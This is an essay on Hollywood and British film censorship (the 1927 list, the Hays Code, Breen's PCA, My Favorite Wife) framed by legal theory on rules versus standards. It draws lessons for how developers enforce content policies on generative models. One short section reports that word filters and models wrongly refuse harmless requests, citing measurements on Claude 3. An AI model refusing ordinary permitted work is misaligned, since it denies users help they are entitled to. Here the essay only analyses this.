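# Rule lists and outcome judgments in regulating depicted content: what film censorship implies for generative models

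## Two ways to regulate what is shown

For much of the twentieth century, film censors in the United States and Britain decided what cinema audiences could see. Companies that build AI systems for producing text and pictures now decide what those systems may produce. Censors and companies have the same two basic methods. They can list specific things that nobody may show, or they can judge a whole work by what it conveys or how it will affect people. Film censors tried both methods for decades, and filmmakers worked hard to get round them, so film history is a natural place to look for lessons about content rules for AI.

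The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America used both methods in *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*, the rules that the big American film companies adopted for themselves in March 1930. The code banned complete nudity, whether "in fact or in silhouette", and any picture that would "lower the moral standards of those who see it". An examiner can apply the nudity ban by checking whether a naked body or its outline appears on screen. To apply the second ban, the examiner has to follow the story, work out whether the audience will side with the thief or the adulterer, and then guess how the picture will affect viewers afterwards.

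The nudity ban is an entry in a rule list, a set of named things that nobody may show or say. A censor applies the list by checking whether a work contains any of them. The ban on lowering moral standards requires an outcome judgment, which is a decision about what a work conveys as a whole or is likely to do to viewers or others, whatever elements it contains.

A censor can judge a work's elements, its meaning or its effects. An element is something the work literally shows or says. The meaning is what a viewer understands by the work, and an effect is something that follows from somebody seeing or making it. A teacher who punishes every child who says "stupid" is judging an element. A teacher who hears one child sneer "nice haircut" at another, and steps in because everybody present took it as an insult, is judging meaning. A teacher who separates two children because one has become too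 frightened to come to school is judging an effect. These judgments can easily differ, since "nice haircut" contains no forbidden word and a child who reads "stupid" aloud from a storybook has insulted nobody.

Rule lists mostly cover elements, and outcome judgments mostly cover meaning or effect, but people usually list an element because they are worried about its meaning or effect. The film companies listed silhouettes, which expose no skin, for the stated reason that they are "frequently more suggestive than actual exposure". Listing them also closed an obvious way round a ban on bare skin. A single sentence can combine the two forms. The association's earlier list, *The Don'ts and Be Carefuls* (1927), barred nudity only where it was "licentious or suggestive", so an examiner checking the list still had to decide what counted as licentious.

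### The legal theory of rules and standards

Legal theorists have long debated the same choice, usually calling the two options "rules" and "standards". Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats a rule as a generalization with a purpose behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. A rule is over-inclusive when it blocks what its purpose would allow, and under-inclusive when it allows what its purpose would block. The driving age is both, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully and some adults do not.

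The nudity ban has both faults. It forbids a two-second shot of a shipwrecked sailor's bare outline crossing a distant beach, though hardly anyone would say the shot lowered a viewer's morals. It also allows a film that makes adultery look like great fun, as long as everybody stays fully dressed.

A rule that covers too much is easier to fix than one that covers too little. Letting the guide dog in narrows the rule, which seems a modest use of authority. Turning the pig away extends the ban to an animal that isn't on the sign, and the pig's owner can reply that whoever wrote the sign chose to leave pigs out. Schauer adds that this apparent difference depends on which kind of official error one considers worse. A filmmaker who has read the list and found a way to convey the forbidden thing without showing it can make much the same argument as the pig's owner.

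An official who asked each time whether the animal would bother the diners would be treating the sign as a rule of thumb. For Schauer, a rule exists only where officials follow it even when it gives the wrong result. He also describes a middle course, in which the official decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule among those merits. He regards all of these as points on a continuum, and most real censorship falls in the middle.

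Cost is one reason to accept the misfires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), an economic analysis of law, defines a rule as a law whose content is settled before people act, and a standard as one whose content is settled only when somebody applies it to what a person has already done. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to settle the answers beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what the standard will mean for what they are planning, and an adjudicator has to work it out again later. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

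Rules give film studios notice. Staff can know before they build a set that a naked silhouette is banned, and can plan around it at almost no cost. If the only rule is that a film must not lower moral standards, they may not learn what that means for their film until they have shot it. Rules also tend to give consistency, since examiners will mostly agree on whether a film shows a naked body but may well disagree on whether it lowers moral standards. Writing a rule is therefore most useful where the same question comes up repeatedly.

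Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. The distinction matters because people tend to blame rules as such for over-inclusiveness that more detail could reduce. "No dogs except guide dogs" is still a rule, and it fits its purpose better than "No dogs" does. Similarly, a longer rule list would fix some of the problems of a short, crude one, but it would be harder to write and to read.

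Schauer calls the virtues of notice and predictability "often overstated" and gives them less weight than most defenders of rules do. He bases his own defense of rules on arguments about error and power.

The argument from error compares two instructions to a police officer. An officer told to ticket every driver who exceeds fifty-five miles an hour only has to determine each car's speed, while one told to "ensure safe driving" must also decide what is safe. The second instruction lets the officer reach the right answer when the speed limit gives a silly one, but it also allows new mistakes, because officials misjudge what is silly. Schauer thinks it would be odd to call the rule immoral because of one obvious mistake if following it produces six mistakes in a thousand cases and free judgment produces ten. He also argues that anyone who wants judges to have wide freedom to do right in each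 case should ask whether they would want Antonin Scalia to have it. Scalia was then a Supreme Court justice, and Schauer evidently did not share his moral and political views. The same concern about bias applies to censors, since an examiner who is shocked by divorce will tend to find that films about divorce lower moral standards.

The argument from power concerns who gets to decide. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least thirty. Even if thirty-five would now be a better proxy for maturity, most people would say that Congress has no right to change the number by itself. A rule list likewise keeps the decision with the people who wrote it, whereas an outcome judgment gives it to whoever examines the film. Schauer thinks the resulting tension cannot be removed. An examiner may be right that a listed scene is harmless, and the people who run the office may still be right to refuse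 an exception, because they are setting policy for every examiner, including those with poor judgment.

An outcome judgment still limits what a censor may consider. An instruction to prevent the lowering of moral standards excludes many considerations, such as whether the film is any good. Decisions made under vague wording can also be predictable. Schauer observes that "Be honorable" can be a precise instruction in a community that shares an understanding of honour, and a screenwriter who had dealt with the same censor for ten years may have known fairly well what the censor meant by moral standards. Schauer does not claim that rules are always better, either. Some official may need the power to revise them when the results become too unjust or too silly for people to tolerate. On his account, the choice between rules and outcome judgments depends on who will be deciding and in what institution,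 which is a good reason to look at particular censors.

### Who censored films

American films faced two layers of control, one run by the industry and the other by government. The studios founded their trade association in 1922 under Will Hays, a former Postmaster General. It adopted the Production Code in 1930 but had little means of enforcing it until 1934, when it created the Production Code Administration (PCA), an office that Joseph Breen led until 1954. According to the Margaret Herrick Library, the Los Angeles film archive that holds the PCA's papers, studios had to submit every screenplay for approval, and every film that a member company released had to carry a seal. Ratings replaced the Code in 1968. At the government level, Chicago gave its police chief power over films in 1907, Pennsylvania passed the first state censorship law in 1911, and eventually seven states and at least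 a hundred cities had boards. These boards could cut or ban a finished film locally even if the PCA had approved it. The studios accepted the Code largely because they hoped it would keep government censorship from spreading.

In Britain, local authorities licensed cinemas, and each could take its own view of a film. The film industry set up the British Board of Film Censors (BBFC) in 1912 to make those decisions uniform, and distributors paid it a fee to examine each film. The BBFC says that, unlike Hollywood, it had no written code and developed its policy through practice until it began publishing guidelines in 2000. Learning on Screen's *BBFC Learning from the Past* notes that local authorities can still cut, reclassify or ban a film, though they rarely do.

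All of these censors could affect a single script. Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office* quotes Breen's letter of 24 August 1939 to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, about a draft called *The Bigger They Are*, later released as *His Girl Friday*. With a few exceptions, Breen found the script acceptable under the Code and reasonably safe from "political censor boards", meaning the state and city ones. One exception was material that he warned the British Board would not approve. So Breen was predicting other censors' judgments as well as applying his own written code.

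### Where content rules act in a generative model

A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large collection of examples, such as text or captioned pictures, and produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request. Its developer normally publishes a content policy, which states what users may not produce with the model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. The most common restrictions, on false or misleading information and on harassment or abuse, each appeared in 26 policies. Only nine policies restricted political content.

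Breen's office could step in at the script or at the finished film. A developer has four points at which to act:

1. The request. A filter can check what the user has typed and block it before the model produces anything.
2. The model's training. Developers can remove unwanted material from the examples the model learns from, and can train the model afterwards to refuse. OpenAI did both with GPT-4, its 2023 model: it reduced the amount of erotic content in the training data and then trained the model to turn down direct requests for illicit advice.
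3. The output. An output classifier, a separate program, examines what the model has produced and decides whether the user receives it.
4. Later human review. Staff can look at material that a program has flagged or a user has reported. By then somebody may already have seen it, so what remains is mostly a penalty. The policies allow developers to limit how many requests a user can make, or to close the account.

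Either method can operate at any of these points. A filter that blocks requests containing certain words applies a rule list, and a reviewer who reads a whole conversation to see what the user wanted makes an outcome judgment. A classifier can do either, depending on what its developer trained it to detect.

The faults of film censorship also recur in generative models. Klyman notes that content restrictions generally cover requests to generate abusive material, but that a user may still ask a model to rate how abusive an existing passage is. A word filter on the request would block both. Anthropic measured how often its Claude 3 models made a similar mistake by refusing harmless requests they took for violations. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies day to day, so a user whose request is refused may have no way of knowing which of the four points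 the refusal came from, or whether a listed word or a judgment about the whole request caused it.

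## Hollywood's written rules: the 1927 list and the 1930 Code

The Production Code grew out of a shorter list that the film companies had adopted in 1927. Maltby describes how a committee under Irving Thalberg, who ran production at Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM), compiled that list from what state and foreign censors had been removing from American films. More than 60 percent of the companies' American sales, and nearly all their foreign ones, came from places with government censors, so a studio that filmed a forbidden scene was likely to pay for footage it couldn't use. Colonel Jason Joy, who ran the trade association's Studio Relations Committee in Hollywood, could only advise the studios, and his best argument was that his advice would save them money.

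Directors could use the list to predict what a censor in Ohio or London would probably cut, and nobody had to agree on the reasons.

The committee sorted the material into two groups. Eleven things could not appear "irrespective of the manner in which they are treated": profanity, licentious or suggestive nudity, the illegal drug trade, "any inference of sex perversion", white slavery (forced prostitution), sex between black and white people, sex hygiene and venereal disease, childbirth, children's sex organs, ridicule of the clergy, and willful offense to any nation, race or creed. Studios could show the subjects in the second group if they took "special care" to treat them without vulgarity and in good taste. Some sources count 25 subjects in this group and others 26, because there are two versions. The association's resolution of June 1927 has 26. The version adopted by an industry trade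 conference that October, and reprinted in the International Review of Educational Cinematography (1929), has 25 because it leaves out religion and religious ceremonies.

The second group included the flag, arson, surgical operations, the institution of marriage, and a man and woman in bed together. Studios could show any of these, so somebody had to judge how they were shown. One entry was "sympathy for criminals", which nobody can identify from a single frame. The reason given for the entry on theft and safe-cracking was the effect that too much detail might have on "the moron". According to Maltby, people at the time widely used that word as a euphemism for the immigrant working class.

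The absolute bans also required some judgment, because an examiner had to decide whether a joke about a vicar amounted to ridicule. The division between the groups was sometimes odd. A film could show drug use, with care, but could not show drug trafficking, even if it portrayed the trafficker as wicked.

### Three drafts of a new code

The arrival of sound led the companies to rewrite the list. Local censors could cut a scene from a silent film without much damage, but with early sound systems the same cut put the picture out of sync with the voices, so producers wanted firmer guidance before filming. They also wanted more freedom. Thalberg argued that characters who could talk could "delicately" discuss subjects that silent films had to avoid. Meanwhile, the association was under attack for the big companies' treatment of independent cinemas, and Maltby argues that it could make concessions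 on film content at less financial risk than on trade practices.

Thalberg wrote one draft in 1929 for a three-person subcommittee, according to *Love Stories and General Principles*, a book chapter on his part in the Code. He held that commercial films existed only to entertain and that nobody should treat them "as education or as a sermon". He proposed repeating the 1927 bans and, in borderline cases, trying to include "compensating moral values". The phrase came to mean punishment, remorse or condemnation that a studio added to a story to offset the wrongdoing in it.

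Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published a film trade paper, wanted something much more ambitious and recruited a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, to write it. Lord thought films had a stronger hold on people than books and reached children and criminals along with everyone else. Maltby attributes the gap between Lord and Thalberg partly to the audiences they had in mind. Thalberg was thinking of the adults in big first-run theaters, who supplied 70 percent of revenue, while Lord was thinking of the children in neighborhood and small-town theaters.

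The website Pre-Code.com reprints a long text as *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930*. Much of its wording matches what Maltby quotes from Lord's draft, so it gives a good idea of how Lord reasoned. He separated sins that repel people, such as murder and cruelty, from sins that attract them, such as adultery and daring robbery, and wanted far more care with the attractive ones. Bedrooms were "perfectly innocent" in themselves but wrong in a farce. Clergymen could not be villains. Lord granted that some are, but he thought viewers who lost respect for a minister would lose respect for religion. Crime "need not always be punished", provided the audience knew it was wrong. So many entries came with a reason that an examiner with this text could often work out what to do about a scene Lord had never thought of.

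Joy tried to write a compromise in January 1930. Like Lord, he wanted films to uphold good and condemn evil, but he gave more weight to "the tone and effect of the picture as a whole" than to single incidents. He thought that in doubtful cases the studio should add scenes that supported accepted moral standards, and that good taste should be "the ruling factor". He also wanted some films for children and others for a smaller, more discerning public. Of the three drafts, Joy's relied most openly on outcome judgment. Quigley found it too much of a compromise and called Lord to Los Angeles to present his own version to the producers.

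### Principles and a list, with nothing to join them

The text that the companies published on 31 March 1930 opened with three General Principles, which came mainly from Lord:

1. No picture may lower the moral standards of those who see it, so the audience's sympathy must never go to crime, wrongdoing, evil or sin.
2. Pictures must present "correct standards of life", subject only to the needs of drama and entertainment.
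3. Pictures must not ridicule the law, natural or human, or create sympathy for breaking it. (Natural law here means the basic principles of right and wrong that conscience dictates.)

After these came the Particular Applications, whose twelve headings run from crime and sex to titles and "repellent subjects". They expanded the 1927 list and added clauses on liquor, adultery, vulgarity and obscenity. The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934) mixes several kinds of rule. Childbirth could never be shown. Seduction and rape could only be suggested, and only where they were essential to the plot. Adultery could be part of the plot if the film neither justified it nor made it attractive. Bedrooms had to be shown with "good taste and delicacy".

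The Code also forbade any "sex relationship between the white and black races" and "sex perversion or any inference to it", which covered homosexuality. A studio could make a film about adultery if the film condemned it, but it could not make one about a black man happily married to a white woman, however it treated the subject. The companies kept the interracial ban from the 1927 list but dropped that list's ban on willful offense to any race. According to *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, an online edition that compares the Code's versions, the ban on interracial sex lasted until 1956 and the one on "sex perversion" until 1961. Making these rules fit their purpose more closely could not have fixed them, because the purpose itself was wrong.

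Maltby points out that the Code contained no explanation of how its principles related to its list. Lord's explanations might have helped, but the association left them out of the published text. A film in which a drug dealer ruins everyone he meets and dies miserably in prison would uphold all three principles but break the list's rule that films must never present the drug trade. A film in which a man gets rich and happy by betraying each of his friends, always within the law, would fall under no entry on the list, though it might well lower somebody's standards. An examiner could not have learned from the Code whether its principles could excuse the first film or condemn the second.

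The enforcement rules also left much room for argument. Under a resolution the association kept secret, studios did not have to submit scripts, and a jury of production heads from the member companies made the final decision on whether a film met the Code's "spirit" and "letter". The association also hid the Catholic role in drafting the Code. That spring the Exhibitors Herald and Moving Picture World (1930) credited the original draft to Thalberg and three other studio executives. For the next three years Joy's committee and the studios argued film by film over how the spirit related to the letter.

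### From scenes to whole themes

Lord reviewed the Code's first year in April 1931. He reported that the "single scenes, words or actions" that had caused most of the worry in 1930 had been dealt with, but that films had now turned to divorce, free love and the effect of marriage on women's freedom. James Wingate, head of New York's censor board, was disturbed by a run of films about kept women and asked whether Joy's committee had changed its standards. The committee's staff debated whether *Back Street* was a kept-woman story or only a love triangle.

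In October 1932, the Jesuit critic Gerard Donnelly conceded that *Back Street* and *Possessed* did not contain "one objectionable line nor a single suggestive scene", but he still placed them "among the most vicious of the past season". He objected to their "thesis" because he thought the films persuaded audiences to approve of immoral conduct. Censors who perfectly applied a list of rules about individual lines and scenes would have passed both films.

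Lord wrote that the new subjects were "fundamentally dangerous" "no matter how delicate or clean the treatment". If the treatment makes no difference, censors gain nothing by looking harder at how each film handles its theme, and the theme can go on the list beside childbirth and the drug trade.

Newspaper coverage of Al Capone inspired *The Doorway to Hell*, *Little Caesar* and several successors, and critics said that boys were treating the gangsters as heroes. The association defended the films as "deterrents, not incentives, to criminal behavior", which was a claim about outcomes, but few of its critics accepted it. In September 1931 it made the submission of scripts compulsory, so that every film would contain "a moral argument" that Joy could use in its defense. The producers' association in Hollywood also banned further gangster films. Howard Hughes's company was already working on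 *Scarface* and had to reconstruct it four times before both the association and the New York censors passed it in May 1932.

Joy observed in December 1931 that with crime "practically denied them" by the gangster ban and ticket sales falling, the studios had naturally turned to sex. They learned to stay just inside the letter of the Code. In *Safe in Hell*, for example, the heroine finally gives up "her life rather than her virtue". By September 1932 Joy counted 24 films about illicit sex among the 111 in production, and the 24 were among the most prominent. Several presented prostitution as a sacrifice that a woman makes for her child or husband. Joy asked Hays whether a film breaks the Code if it seems to suggest that adultery is wrong in general but right in the circumstances it depicts. Three years later several studios tried to get around the gangster ban with films about "G-Men", or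 federal agents, until British censors objected to those too.

### Compensating moral values

Thalberg had intended compensating moral values to be used in borderline cases, and Joy had seen them as one part of weighing a whole film, but in 1933 they became a routine demand. That March, with the banks shut and the studios fearing bankruptcy, Hays persuaded the companies to promise stricter enforcement. One studio official noticed that the committee had stopped writing "it is recommended" in its letters and started writing "it is inadmissible".

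Wingate, who had by then left New York to replace Joy, wrote to the studio RKO in April about *Bed of Roses*. He wanted "positive qualities of retribution and regeneration" to counterbalance the "apparent glorifying of an unscrupulous adventuress". He said the film needed these to meet the Code's general provisions as well as its specific ones. This gave studios a practical answer to the question the Code had left open. They could show a good deal of wrongdoing if they included enough punishment or repentance to balance it.

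Under Breen, who effectively ran the committee from August 1933, the balance became a formula. Maltby describes "a calculus of retribution or coincidence", by which the story either punished the guilty or revealed that a sympathetic character had been innocent all along. The test had started as a judgment about the whole film, but an examiner could now apply it much as he applied the ban on naked silhouettes, except that he checked for a required element instead of a forbidden one.

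Lord, by contrast, had warned that condemning evil at the end was no use if the audience remembered "only the apparent joy of the sin", and he had not insisted on punishment. A film that made crime look delightful for seventy minutes and then showed five minutes of prison would satisfy the formula but might well fail Lord's test. The formula could also spoil a story. The heroine of Sinclair Lewis's novel *Ann Vickers* flouts moral convention, and Breen insisted that RKO's version contain "a clear distinction between right and wrong". Maltby judged that the changes damaged the plot and confused the theme until the film contradicted itself.

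Moral plots did not satisfy reformers. Once Joy had the means to secure a moral story, critics said that the harm came from the glamour of what was on screen. One disturbed reviewer of *Possessed* reported that a girl in the next seat had said of Clark Gable, "I would live with him too, under any conditions." An overheard remark is poor evidence of what films do to people, but it illustrates a real difficulty, which is that a moral ending would not make Gable less attractive.

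The Payne Fund studies, a five-year program of research on children and films, provided better evidence about effects. They found that movies could arouse emotion and influence attitudes, but that the effect depended on a child's age and social situation, and that films mostly reinforced values children already held. These findings disappointed the reform group that had sponsored the research. Henry James Forman's popular digest, *Our Movie-Made Children*, drew instead on the most sensational confessions one researcher had collected from young filmgoers.

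### The Production Code Administration

Breen wanted the power to stop objectionable productions, and he helped organize the outside pressure that got it for him. In April 1934 a committee of Catholic bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. A Philadelphia boycott aimed at the theaters of Warner Bros., the most stubborn studio, reportedly cut receipts by 40 percent. On 13 June the association's board renamed Joy's old committee the PCA, put Breen in charge and gave it a larger staff. It also abolished the producers' jury, so studios could appeal only to the board. The member companies agreed to require the seal and accepted a $25,000 fine for violations, but Maltby calls the fine window dressing. The association never tried to collect it, and would probably have broken antitrust law if it had.

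The June resolution required the PCA to tell a studio in writing where a film broke the Code, whether by "theme, treatment or incident", so Breen could object to a theme as formally as to a word. He had no power to reject a script. His only binding decision was to refuse a seal to a finished film, and by then the studio had spent its money, so producers had good reason to settle matters earlier. In his harshest letters, he was often starting a negotiation. He told Jack Warner that the story of *Each Dawn I Die* was "thoroughly and completely unacceptable" in its present form, which in practice meant that the two sides should discuss changes. Writers left in lines they expected to lose, hoping to trade them for others, and the PCA continued Joy's practice of allowing hints that only worldly viewers would understand.

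Breen's discretion extended well beyond morals. His letters mixed rulings under the Code with predictions about other censors and the industry's general wish to avoid offending powerful people. To make *Winterset* sound less radical, he suggested that RKO replace "capitalist" with a word like "lunatic". In 1938 Francis Harmon, an assistant to Hays, investigated the extent of the PCA's authority and asked for a "reasonably clear and predictable definition" of it. Harmon argued that if a controversial film contained nothing indecent and nothing on the Code's list, the PCA should ask only whether it treated its subject fairly and honestly, not whether it was "desirable". The association narrowed the PCA's authority the following year, mainly because the Justice Department had brought an antitrust suit against the big companies. Schauer's concern about who gets to decide applies here, since an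 office that began by regulating depictions of sex and crime had come to edit political vocabulary.

Historians disagree about how much changed in 1934. In the official story, told in Hays's memoirs and an admiring book by Raymond Moley, the companies adopted the Code, neglected it while the Depression cut attendance, and reformed only when Catholics threatened a boycott. *Pre-Code Hollywood* (Doherty, 1999) gives a modern version, describing compliance before July 1934 as "a verbal agreement". Some evidence supports this account. Paramount's new head of production decided in 1932 "to be as daring as possible" and signed Mae West. Breen wrote to a Jesuit editor that nobody in Hollywood cared a damn for the Code.

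Maltby (2003), in *More Sinned Against than Sinning*, disputes the common belief that nobody enforced the Code until 1934. He argues that the usual picture of these years rests on about 25 films, roughly one percent of Hollywood's output, while Joy's committee and the state boards were getting stricter. By his figures, the Code reduced the boards' cuts by 30 to 50 percent. Breen had won over most of the studios by March 1934, a month before the bishops announced the Legion. The industry then exaggerated its earlier sins because a public show of repentance helped it fend off federal regulation. Flinders University, which holds a digital archive of the association's papers, also calls the claim that the Code went unapplied "quite without foundation", but Maltby is one of the archive's two chief researchers, so the two sources are not independent.

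Maltby's account seems stronger. The ban on gangster films and the four versions of *Scarface* are hard to reconcile with neglect, and Breen was campaigning for tougher enforcement when he wrote that letter. But enforcement did change in 1934. The producers' jury had let *A Farewell to Arms* through in December 1932 because of its literary quality, and there was no such jury after June 1934. The two accounts also suggest different lessons about rule lists. In the official story, the list failed because nobody applied it, while in Maltby's, Joy's staff did apply it and people complained instead about things that weren't in it.

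### Patching the list

The list kept growing even though the PCA had wide powers. The association added twelve regulations on crime, which the online edition of the Code dates to 1938. They forbade showing criminals with machine guns, and also forbade "off-stage sounds" of the guns firing, so a film could not let the audience hear a massacre behind a door instead. Films could not show criminals killing law officers, a category that explicitly included private detectives and bank guards. They also could not show any new trick for hiding a gun.

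A film could depict a kidnapping only if it was not the main theme, the victim was not a child, the film gave no details of the crime, the kidnappers made no profit, and they were punished. The last condition made compensating moral values a rule in the list. The twelfth regulation again required a judgment about outcomes, because it barred films about crime and minors if they would "incite demoralizing imitation" among the young.

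Each change to the rules makes sense as a response to something filmmakers had done or might do. Together the changes did little to reduce the amount of crime on screen, one of the complaints. In September 1939 Breen estimated that crime stories made up 53 percent of all films in production.

The profanity clause grew even faster. Until November 1939 it listed eight words and expressions, among them "hell", "damn" and "S.O.B.", and banned other vulgar language in general. The new version listed several dozen, "including, but not limited to" alley cat (applied to a woman), toilet gags, the noise of a raspberry, and jokes about traveling salesmen and farmers' daughters. It also covered cries of "fire", presumably because someone in the theater might think there was a real fire.

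Many entries needed a note about meaning. The list banned "nuts" except when it meant crazy, and "fairy" only "in a vulgar sense". "Pansy", another slang word for a gay man, had no such note, so the rule, read literally, also banned it as the name of the flower. "Damn" and "hell" gained an exception for historical scenes and literary quotations, as long as the result did not offend good taste. The exception helped *Gone with the Wind*, which opened the next month and kept the novel's "damn" in Clark Gable's last line.

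The same amendment listed words that other censors always cut, such as "bum" and "bloody" in England, along with ten ethnic slurs that studios should leave out because they offended audiences, especially abroad. Twelve years after Thalberg's committee, the association was still compiling other censors' cuts, and it was also recording its own. In his letter about *His Girl Friday*, Breen had asked for "lousy" to be removed, and about two months later the association added the word to the printed list.

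## Suggestion agreed with the censor: My Favorite Wife and The Lady Eve

Neither Joy nor Breen tried to remove every hint of sex from American films, so the growing list of banned words gives a misleading picture of the PCA's daily work. In 1931 Joy wrote that studios could tell stories in a way that let "the sophisticated mind" draw conclusions while inexperienced viewers noticed nothing. For example, if a couple kiss, the picture fades out, and the next scene shows them at breakfast, an adult can guess that they slept together, while a child may not.

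The policy followed from the companies' decision not to rate films by age. Anyone could buy a ticket to any film, so studios needed the same scene to appeal to both innocent and sophisticated viewers, as Maltby explains. Filmmakers therefore let knowing viewers infer forbidden content that the film never confirmed. The historian Ruth Vasey named this method "the principle of deniability", and Maltby stresses that it moved responsibility for a film's meaning from the producer to the viewer. If a clergyman complained that the couple had obviously slept together, the studio could reply that the film showed no such thing and that he had imagined it.

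Suggestion led to "an instability of meaning", according to Lea Jacobs, a historian of the Code. *Sacred Intimacies* (Glitre, 2025) draws on her finding that films of the Breen years left a sexual interpretation unconfirmed and sometimes contradicted it through action or dialogue. In *Dead End*, for example, a woman's past and a few scraps of dialogue suggest that she has a venereal disease, a subject the Code banned, but she also has a cough, so a viewer can decide that it's tuberculosis. Plots still had to be clear about right and wrong, because Breen insisted on compensating moral values, so the vagueness was concentrated in particular incidents. Viewers of Greta Garbo's *Camille* could be sure that the heroine had sinned, but not exactly when or how.

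A hint stops being deniable once enough people know what it stands for. In 1935 the PCA insisted that a shot of rain falling on a door be cut from *The Devil Is a Woman* because the image, though innocent in itself, signified prostitution.

The PCA often helped invent the hints. Maltby repeats a story in which the director Josef von Sternberg, describing a planned film to Breen, said the two leads would have "a brief romantic interlude". Breen told him, in much coarser language, to say what he meant. "We can help you make a story about adultery, if you want," he added, but not if Sternberg kept using that phrase. Breen wanted plain speech in his office so they could agree on how to be indirect on screen. In *Bachelor Mother* (1939), Ginger Rogers and David Niven never seem to notice how improper their situation looks. A New York Times reviewer credited the director, Garson Kanin, with this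 sober acting, but Maltby says it was the PCA's work.

### My Favorite Wife

Kanin's next encounter with Breen, over *My Favorite Wife* (1940), is unusually well documented. In the film, the lawyer Nick Arden (Cary Grant) has a court declare his wife Ellen (Irene Dunne) dead, seven years after a shipwreck, and marries Bianca (Gail Patrick). Ellen comes home the same day from the island where she has been living with another survivor, Stephen Burkett (Randolph Scott). The plot depends on three questions that the Code barred any character from asking aloud: whether Nick will sleep with his new wife, whether Ellen slept with Burkett, and whether Nick and Ellen will sleep together again.

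On 24 November 1939 Breen rejected the script because of "its general offensive sex suggestiveness". Glitre points out that the phrase "sex suggestiveness" does not appear in the Code. Breen was judging the flavor of the whole story, although he backed up the judgment with clauses about the sanctity of marriage and subjects unfit for comedy. He had five main concerns:

1. The action at the hotel where Nick and Bianca go for their honeymoon.
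2. The many suggestive references to Ellen and Burkett's seven years on the island.
3. The many scenes of Bianca waiting for Nick to come to bed.
4. A scene in which the children walk into Ellen's bedroom while Nick is there.
5. The suggestion, near the end, that Nick wants to share Ellen's bed before a court has annulled his second marriage.

Four days later Breen met Kanin and J. R. McDonough, who represented the studio, RKO. The next day Breen sent McDonough a six-page letter of notes on individual scenes, based on an "understanding" that he did not explain in the letter. Four of the five elements reached the screen in some form, and only the children's visit to the bedroom was dropped.

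Breen was himself rather coy in the letter, complaining that the hotel scenes gave "the impression of the D.F., which we spoke about yesterday". Glitre asked two experts on the PCA what the initials stood for, and their guesses included "Delayed Fulfilment" and a ruder version of the same idea. Kanin soon wrote asking Breen not to mention the D.F. so often, because it reminded him of his life. Eight days after rejecting the script, Breen signed his reply "Yours for bigger and better D.F's and more prolonged."

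Many of Breen's notes concerned details an examiner could check. The hotel scenes had to take place in sitting rooms, and no hotel bed could appear; the film does both. Other notes concerned faces and tone of voice. Bellboys must not "smirk", the waiter must not eye Bianca, and Bianca must not seem "impatient", the PCA's euphemism for wanting sex. Kanin followed these less strictly. Bianca still calls "Nick, I'm waiting!" when he hangs back to talk to Ellen, but the line now means something different. In the shooting script she starts tenderly, asking whether her "darling" is coming up, and gets more insistent each time. In the film she is stern and then cross, and Patrick plays her as a bad-tempered woman whose husband keeps wandering off. The revision removed the seductive tone and a pun on "coming up" from these lines, though the pun survives in a telephone conversation at the hotel.

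The hotel scenes rely on a misunderstanding. Ellen follows the newlyweds there and tells the desk clerk that she is "not exactly" Nick's wife, so the clerk concludes that she is his mistress. The audience knows that she is his wife and that a court has just declared her dead, so viewers can laugh at the clerk's dirty mind without sharing it. Glitre uses the film scholar Jane Greene's term for this, a "mutual interference gag", in which two characters understand the same event differently and the audience knows why. Once the innocent explanation was secure, Kanin could make the innuendo quite obvious. Muted trumpets play a mocking bit of "The Wedding March", and the clerk raises his eyebrows to a "ping" in the music.

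Greene distinguishes this from a double-meaning gag, where one line or action has an innocent sense and a risqué one that don't depend on each other. Delivery matters much more in a double-meaning gag, since an actor who winks tells the audience which sense to choose. The riskiest scene in the film uses both gags. Bianca, baffled by Nick's behavior, has called in a doctor who appears to be a psychiatrist. Nick has come home to fetch dry clothes for Ellen, who fell into a swimming pool, and the doctor finds him holding dresses against himself in front of a mirror. Audiences in 1940 would have connected a man in women's clothes with homosexuality, which the Code banned even by inference. Grant plays the moment deadpan and shows no embarrassment, asking "Y'think it matches?" as if the doctor were a shop assistant.

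The PCA had helped to bring this scene about by advising RKO to change the scenes about Nick's reluctance so that Bianca would believe "her husband is insane". The advice replaced a sexual problem with a mental one, but it also made the scenes much vaguer. The doctor never names Nick's condition and says only that there are "hundreds of such cases". Glitre observes that a viewer could now suspect impotence, homosexuality, frustration or plain eccentricity. A blunter scene would have had only one improper meaning. She finds the revised version potentially queer, and accepts that other viewers might find it homophobic.

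At the end, Ellen learns by telephone that the court has annulled Nick's marriage to Bianca, but she doesn't tell Nick. He keeps inventing reasons to come into her bedroom. She teasingly tells him to come back at Christmas, so he bursts in with a leer, dressed as Santa Claus. Ellen laughs and lies back on the bed. Glitre struggles to find an innocent reading of this. The PCA had asked for "the greatest possible care" with the scene, but it seems to have been satisfied that the couple were legally married and that the audience knew it, even though Nick still believes he is trying to commit adultery.

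The PCA applied its standards unevenly. In *Bluebeard's Eighth Wife* (1938), a wife refuses to sleep with her husband until he has a nervous breakdown, and the PCA found "little that is reasonably censorable" in the story. Glitre concludes that the office was shocked by a newly married woman's desire but took a man's for granted. The reputation of the director, Ernst Lubitsch, also made Breen lenient, so this double standard may not be the only explanation. Still, Schauer thought people should worry about this sort of bias before giving officials wide discretion.

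### The Lady Eve

Preston Sturges, who wrote and directed *The Lady Eve* (1941), gave Breen more to object to. Jean (Barbara Stanwyck), a cardsharp working an ocean liner with her father, sets out to fleece Charles Pike (Henry Fonda) and falls in love with him. Pike is a rich, shy snake expert who has just spent a year up the Amazon. *How he (mostly) got away with it* (Bernstein, 2015) examines the PCA's files on the film, which contain only two letters from Breen before the film received its seal.

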